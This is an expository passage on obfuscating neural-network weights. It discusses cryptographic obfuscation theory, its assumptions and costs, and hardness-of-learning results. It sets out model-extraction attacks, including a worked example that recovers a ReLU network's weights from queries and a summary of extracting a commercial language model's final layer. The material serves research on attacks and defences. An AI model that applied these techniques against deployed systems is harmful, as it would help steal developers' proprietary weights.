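The difficulty here also depends on the arithmetic. If the array contains real numbers and A, B and C are rotations, the SVD gives a canonical form for typical arrays. The attacker lays the matrices in the stack side by side to form one wide matrix. The key multiplies this matrix by A on the left and by some rotation on the right. A therefore rotates the left singular vectors, which lets the attacker undo A up to signs. The attacker removes B and C by doing the same in the other two directions.

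### What a network would need

Stacking the query-key products W_QᵀW_K of all the heads in a transformer layer gives a three-way array. If a defender rotates the vectors that pass between layers by S, each product M_h becomes SM_hSᵀ. But function-preserving transformations can only reorder the heads, not mix them, so the unknown C is just a permutation, and the problem lacks the third change of basis that makes tensor isomorphism hard. Once the attacker has matched the heads, the equations M′_hS = SM_h are linear in S.

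A designer could try to supply it with an unusual architecture, for example one whose layers multiply pairs of hidden values, so that each layer's weights form a three-way array. But users have to supply inputs, so the input coordinates are public and the same in every version. The first layer then has only one unknown matrix, M₁, on its output side. An attacker with two complete versions can usually find M₁ by solving linear equations, undo it on the input side of the second layer, solve for M₂, and continue to the last layer. This attack works on any stack of layers with an invertible matrix as the key between each pair, as long as the hidden values are not redundant. LESS and MEDS have no public input coordinates, because nobody has to feed data into a code in fixed coordinates.

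To prove that a function-preserving transformation of a network's weights is hard to undo, one would have to reduce a problem such as code equivalence or tensor isomorphism to undoing it. The reduction would have to encode random codes or arrays over a finite field as real-valued weights that look like those of a trained model. No function-preserving transformation described so far comes with such a reduction. The resemblance between McEliece's public key and scrambled weights is therefore only an analogy, and the difficulty of recovering McEliece's secret matrices is not evidence that weights are hard to unscramble.

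## Obfuscating the whole network as a program

A neural network is a program, and cryptographers have a general theory of how to hide a program's internals. An obfuscator is an algorithm that turns any program into another that computes the same function but is, in some precise sense, unintelligible. An obfuscator does not rely on special algebra in the network, such as the matrices that cancel in an attention head. Results about obfuscators therefore apply to every function-preserving transformation.

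Most of the theorems concern Boolean circuits, which compute on bits with simple logic gates. A network is such a circuit if its numbers have fixed precision and its inputs have a maximum length, but the circuit is large. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes a few hundred gates, so a model with 8 billion weights needs several trillion gates to process one token.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

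Ideally, someone who holds an obfuscated program could learn nothing from it except what they could learn by running it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, call this the virtual black-box property. An obfuscator O has it if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C,

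| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1] | is negligible in the size of C.

The attacker reads the obfuscated circuit O(C) and outputs one bit. The simulator knows the size of C and can query C on any input, but cannot read C itself.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof relies on the fact that someone who holds a program, unlike someone who can only query it, can give it to another program as input.

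Let α and β be random strings of k bits each. Program C outputs β on input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Anyone who holds obfuscated versions of both programs can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C and get 1, because obfuscation does not change what either program computes.

Someone who can only query the two programs sees only zeros unless they guess α or β. For k = 128, a trillion queries succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷, so to this person C looks just like a program Z that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can run D on it, and D outputs 1 for C but 0 for Z. The code therefore reveals a bit that queries do not, however well the obfuscator has scrambled it. The same result holds for a single program with an extra input bit that selects C or D.

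When the programs are circuits, D accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated version of C may be too long to fit. Barak and colleagues therefore design D to output the bits of α in encrypted form and to perform single logic operations on encrypted bits. The attacker uses these operations to run C on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and D then checks whether the result decrypts to β.

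A stronger version of the theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, there are families of circuits that nobody can learn efficiently from queries, but whose original code anyone can reconstruct from any program that computes the same function. Every function-preserving transformation of these circuits is therefore easy to undo exactly. Letting the transformed program make occasional random errors does not prevent this.

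Such circuits can even be shallow neural networks. Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, Barak and colleagues build them from a constant number of layers of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold. If z is the weighted sum minus the threshold, and z is an integer, then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU network can compute each gate.

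Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and it does not show that anyone could reconstruct the original weights of an ordinary language model. Some simple programs, such as those that check a password, do have virtual black-box obfuscators under suitable assumptions.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposes a weaker definition that the counterexample does not rule out. An efficient algorithm iO is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions. The circuit it outputs must always compute the same function as the circuit it is given, and no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) whenever C₀ and C₁ are circuits of the same size that agree on every input.

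For example, let C₀ be a network with integer weights and C₁ the same network with its hidden units reordered. A developer obfuscates one of them. Even an attacker who has both original networks can do only negligibly better than guessing at identifying which one the developer obfuscated.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) shows that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides as much as possible. Whatever an efficient attacker can learn from iO(C₀), they could also learn from any equivalent circuit C₁ of the same size, because they could run the obfuscator on C₁ to get iO(C₁), which they cannot tell apart from iO(C₀).

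This makes indistinguishability obfuscation a benchmark for all other function-preserving transformations. Suppose a transformation T hides some fact about the weights W from anyone who reads T(W). The developer can instead pad W with useless gates to the size of T(W) and publish the obfuscated version, iO(W). An attacker who could find the fact in iO(W) could also find it in T(W), by obfuscating T(W) first. Barak and colleagues prove a similar result and call it competitiveness.

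The argument works only if the attacker has all of T(W), because nobody can run an obfuscator on a fragment of a program. It therefore does not cover an intruder who collects pieces of several versions.

The definition also requires the two circuits to produce exactly the same outputs, which ordinary computer arithmetic rarely allows. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Reordering hidden units changes the order of such sums, and rotating the weights changes how the products are rounded. If the outputs differ in the last digit on even one input, the definition provides no guarantee.

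Integer arithmetic solves this problem for permutations, but a rotation usually turns integer weights into fractions. Barak and colleagues also define a stronger kind of obfuscator, which hides the difference between two circuits unless someone can efficiently find an input on which their outputs differ. It would not help with rotations, because running the original and rotated networks on a few inputs would probably turn up such an input.

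### What the guarantee means for weights

Indistinguishability obfuscation only partly protects against exact recovery, and it doesn't address the attacker's other two possible goals, equally good weights and matching. It hides which of several exactly equivalent networks of equal size the developer started with. A uniformly random rotation does the same without any assumption, but within a smaller class of networks.

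As with rotations, the attacker keeps any prior knowledge, such as a public base model close to the original. An extreme case is the family of circuits from which anyone can reconstruct the original code. These circuits can still be given indistinguishability obfuscations, if any circuits can, but the family contains only one possible original for each function.

An intruder who copies the whole obfuscated network has a working model, as with any function-preserving transformation. Barak and colleagues note that anyone given an obfuscated program can output that same program, whereas someone who can only query the original may be unable to produce any program that does the same job.

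The guarantee is only that the obfuscated network is no more useful to an attacker than any equivalent network of the same size. The ordinary weights, padded to that size, are one such network and may be easy to fine-tune, so obfuscation is not guaranteed to prevent attackers from modifying a published model.

Obfuscation could even help a thief remove a watermark. A developer might give each customer a differently permuted copy of a model, so that a leaked copy would identify who leaked it. But a thief could obfuscate the copy, and the result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscation of the unmarked model. Barak and colleagues use this idea to prove that efficient indistinguishability obfuscators cannot coexist with a broad class of watermarks that leave a program's function unchanged.

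### An obfuscator whose versions all fit together

The definition also does not rule out matching. Let O be a procedure that outputs the same canonical form for all equivalent programs. Two equivalent programs then have identical obfuscations, which nobody can tell apart, so O satisfies the definition perfectly. If a server used O to produce a new version of its weights every hour, all the versions would be the same, and an intruder could combine pieces from any of them.

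Barak and colleagues show that indistinguishability obfuscators exist if they may run for exponential time. The obfuscator searches all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original.

For some kinds of program, the canonical form is easy to compute. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of ordered decision diagrams, which are flow charts that branch on the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm finds it. Outputting this diagram is therefore a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation. But if the program checks a password, anyone can read the password from the smallest diagram.

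A typical attention layer without rotary position encoding also has a canonical form that is easy to compute. In exact arithmetic, applying the procedure that defeats scheduled rotations and then sorting the heads produces this form, so the two steps together are a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for such layers.

The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation does not require any problem to be hard. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the smallest equivalent circuit for every program, so perfect indistinguishability obfuscation would exist even though one-way functions would not. An efficient virtual black-box obfuscator, by contrast, would itself give a one-way function.

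This argument concerns the definition, and practical constructions would not output canonical forms. They use fresh random numbers for every run, so pieces from two runs would probably not fit together. To rely on this, a developer would need a separate definition that covers fragments and a proof that the construction meets it.

### The assumptions behind the constructions

Goldwasser and Rothblum also show why general obfuscation needs unproved assumptions. If an obfuscator worked for all 3-CNF formulas (a simple kind of logical formula) and hid the original circuit even from attackers with unlimited computing power, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most experts believe that this hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, does not collapse.

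For years, every proposed obfuscator rested on a new assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based only on problems that people had studied for other reasons. They make four assumptions:

| Assumption | What no efficient algorithm can do |
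|---|---|
| SXDH | Given gˣ and gʸ, tell gˣʸ from a random element, in either of two groups linked by a bilinear map |
| LWE | Tell noisy linear equations from random numbers, with a modulus much larger than the errors |
| LPN over a large prime field | Do the same when most equations are exact and a small fraction are corrupted |
| Local pseudorandom generator | Tell n^(1+τ) output bits from random ones, although each depends on only a constant number of the n seed bits |

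A bilinear map takes one element from each group and multiplies their hidden exponents. In the LPN assumption, the error rate for a secret of length ℓ is 1/ℓ^δ, for some δ between 0 and 1. With ℓ = 10,000 and δ = ½, 1% of the equations are wrong, but the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

Earlier work had reduced the problem to building a pseudorandom generator whose seed is partly public and whose output is a polynomial of degree 2 in the private part. Local generators usually have a higher degree. Jain and colleagues publish the seed σ of a local generator in masked form, b = sA + e + σ, where s is a short secret vector and e is a sparse error. If e were zero, σ would equal b − sA. Substituting b − sA for σ and computing products of the entries of s in advance reduces the degree to 2. Because e is sparse, the substitution gives the wrong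 value for only a few output bits, and a short secret correction fixes them.

The proof requires subexponential hardness, meaning that even attacks running for 2^(nᶜ) steps, for some constant c > 0, must fail. Proofs of this kind typically replace one circuit with the other, input by input. A circuit with L input bits has 2^L inputs, so an attacker's advantage at each step must be smaller than 2^−L for the total to stay negligible.

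Two later papers shortened the list of assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over F_p, DLIN, and PRGs in NC^0* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) removed LWE and replaced SXDH with a related assumption about bilinear maps. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) replaced the local generator with a second variant of LPN, in which each equation contains only a few of the unknowns.

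*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) weakens the hardness assumption needed to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length. Earlier constructions needed subexponentially hard obfuscation for circuits, whereas this one needs only polynomially hard obfuscation. It guarantees indistinguishability only for pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a certain weak system of arithmetic. This restriction might not matter much for weights, because permuted networks are equivalent for a simple algebraic reason.

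### Attacks on the lattice-based candidates

All the constructions from well-studied assumptions use bilinear maps, which a quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) is one of several proposals for a replacement that would resist quantum attacks. The candidates are mostly based on lattices, and they assume that LWE stays hard even when the attacker receives certain hints.

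One prominent assumption of this kind is evasive LWE. The attacker sees a matrix B, the product SB with small errors added, and a hint K with small entries such that BK = P. The obvious way to use the hint is to multiply the noisy SB by K, which gives SP with somewhat larger errors. Evasive LWE assumes that the hint is useful in no other way, so if noisy versions of SB and SP together look random, the noisy SB should still look random to someone who has K.

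This turned out to be false in general. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE*, a 2025 CRYPTO paper, refutes every known variant in which the random choices behind the matrices stay secret. It uses a zeroizing attack, in which the attacker finds combinations that cancel all the large terms and leave equations in the small errors. These equations do not wrap around at the modulus, so the attacker can solve them much like the equations from BLISS signatures.

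*Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, by Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, gives the first attacks even on the variants with public random choices, which some researchers had considered safe. Hsieh, Jain and Lin respond to the weaknesses in earlier assumptions by proposing a new one in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that every current lattice-based candidate rests on a new, non-standard assumption, and that many of these are already broken. They try to narrow the problem by asking whether LWE alone would be enough to turn an obfuscator for a small class of functions into one for all programs. Their title indicates that pseudorandom functions are such a class.

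Some kinds of proof may also be impossible. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) concerns the quantum version of the problem and reductions that use an attacker only by querying it. The argument uses a hypothetical attacker with unlimited computing power that breaks the obfuscation, and an efficient imitation that the reduction cannot distinguish from that attacker. A reduction that worked with the unlimited attacker would also work with the imitation, and together they would efficiently solve the problem that the reduction assumed to be hard.

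### Running cost

Nobody can obfuscate a useful neural network in this way today. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026) states that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical". Its construction speeds up one step, the conversion of a kind of encryption into an obfuscator, by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸. The security proof relies on LWE, on a secret-coin form of evasive LWE, and on a new assumption introduced in the paper.

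After this improvement, the conversion takes less than 10⁻³¹% of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program once. Even if the conversion took only a nanosecond, a single run would take over 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years.

The team has also written software for parts of an earlier version. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. These figures understate the time and storage that a complete, secure version would need. According to Suegami's (2025) workshop slides, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the software encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only linear operations in one central step, and may have used parameters too small to be secure.

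The roadmap on the *Machina iO* page of PSE, the Ethereum research group behind the software, lists obfuscation for 64 or more input bits among its aims for 2026. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens needs 18 bits to specify each token, so a 128-token prompt has 2,304 input bits.

### Recovering weights from outputs

Even a faster obfuscator could not hide weights that the network's outputs reveal. Suppose an efficient algorithm E can recover a network's weights, up to symmetries such as the order of the hidden units, by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. An attacker can run E on any transformed version of the network. Every version gives the same outputs, so E returns the same weights each time, provided it makes the same random choices. E therefore computes a canonical form of the network that no function-preserving transformation can change, whatever key it uses.

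Such an algorithm would also make virtual black-box obfuscation trivial for these networks. The developer could run E on the original network and publish the result, which contains only what queries would have revealed. This would satisfy the definition perfectly, but it would hide only which symmetric version of the network the developer started from.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives an algorithm for recovering a ReLU network's weights from its outputs. It uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear except at kinks, where the input to one of its hidden units passes through zero. Each kink reveals that unit's weights.

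For example, let the hidden network be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 3) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 4).

The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and increases x₁ from 0 to 5 in steps of 1. The outputs are 4, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 18. The slope changes from 2 to 4 at x₁ = 3, so there is a kink at (3, 0). The attacker then varies x₂ slightly on both sides of the kink and finds that the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (4, 5).

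The difference, (2, 6), is the first hidden unit's weight vector multiplied by its outgoing weight. The unit's input is zero at (3, 0), so its constant term must be −6, and the attacker can write the unit as ReLU(2x₁ + 6x₂ − 6) with an outgoing weight of 1. These weights differ from the originals only by the usual rescaling and compute the same function.

The attacker still has to find out on which side of the kink the unit is active, because ReLU(−2x₁ − 6x₂ + 6) has a kink in the same place with the same change of gradient. This follows from ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which has no kink. With one hidden layer, the linear part of the function helps determine the side. In a deep network, the attacker has to determine the signs for each layer before moving on to the next, and trying all the combinations takes exponential time.

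Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The outputs of their copy differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs in polynomial time. They tested it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units, where exhaustive search would have had to try 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs per layer. Their method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

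### How far extraction reaches

The 2024 result concerned only the signs, and assumed that the attacker had already found the weights up to sign. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues later reported that the original method for finding those weights could barely get past the third layer of such a network, because errors build up with depth and inactive units hide some of the weights behind them. Their improved method recovered all eight layers, each matching the original on at least 95% of the input space.

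Other attacks can work with less detailed outputs, and some need only the label that a classifier chooses, such as "dog" or "car". They search for inputs on the boundary between two labels. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described such an attack that runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), argue that its assumptions become unrealistic in deeper layers, where satisfying them can take exponentially many queries. They propose a method that instead uses interactions between layers. Work on the problem continued in 2026, for instance in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

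Researchers have also extended extraction to other kinds of network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a polynomial-time attack on networks that use a variant of ReLU. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers extracting convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, without knowing their architecture. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on deep networks with other nonlinear functions.

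A defence against extraction has to change the function, for example by rounding the outputs or training the network differently. Kurian and Aysu proposed Train to Defend, which changes the training, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports breaking it.

Nobody appears to have recovered the inner layers of a large transformer from its outputs. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they have no kinks. Their inputs are sequences of tokens, which an attacker cannot vary by tiny amounts. They are also thousands of times larger than the networks in these experiments. Extraction often depends on very accurate outputs, but language models usually run at low precision.

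The final layer is an exception. To choose the next token, a language model computes a vector of scores z = Wh, where h might have 4,096 entries and z one entry for each of 150,000 tokens. All the score vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who collects slightly more than 4,096 of them can find this subspace with an SVD, which gives W up to an unknown invertible matrix. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models for less than 20 dollars, even though the interface revealed only some of the scores. The developer could have changed the unknown matrix without affecting the outputs.

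### Networks that are hard to learn

Extraction cannot work efficiently on every network if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka prove that, under such assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers from random examples with Gaussian inputs and noise-free outputs.

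Their proof is a reduction from Learning with Rounding, a relative of LWE that rounds each result instead of adding a random error. With the earlier secret (3, 5) and modulus 17, rounding to a scale of four values might turn the exact results 13 and 6 into 3 and 1. A ReLU network can compute these rounded results, with the secret stored in its weights. Anyone who could learn the network from random examples could therefore solve Learning with Rounding.

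*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for a single hidden layer, but only if the examples contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The proof assumes that a continuous version of LWE is hard.

An attacker who holds a working model can choose its inputs instead of relying on random examples. In the rounding problem, an attacker who chooses the coefficients can query 1, 2, 3 and further multiples of s₁ alone and soon find s₁. Daniely and Granot's algorithm uses chosen queries to extract three-layer ReLU networks (those with two hidden layers) exactly, under mild conditions on the weights. So the theorem about random examples does not protect a model that people can run freely.

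Some networks do resist chosen queries. Certain pseudorandom functions have circuits with only a few layers of threshold gates, so ReLU networks can compute them, and their outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the key. An attacker might still find kinks in such a network by trying inputs between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that some networks of constant depth are hard to learn even from queries, adapting a technique by Daniely and Vardi that makes the output zero wherever these kinks would show. These networks are built for the purpose, and the theorems don't establish how hard it is to learn typical trained ones.

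Hardness of learning also does not hide anything from someone who can read the weights. In the simplest version of these networks, the secret key is plainly visible in the weights. Hardness of learning only means that a transformation might be able to hide something, and the circuits of Barak and colleagues show that even then, every transformation may fail. But in 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some other networks have properties that no efficient inspection can find.
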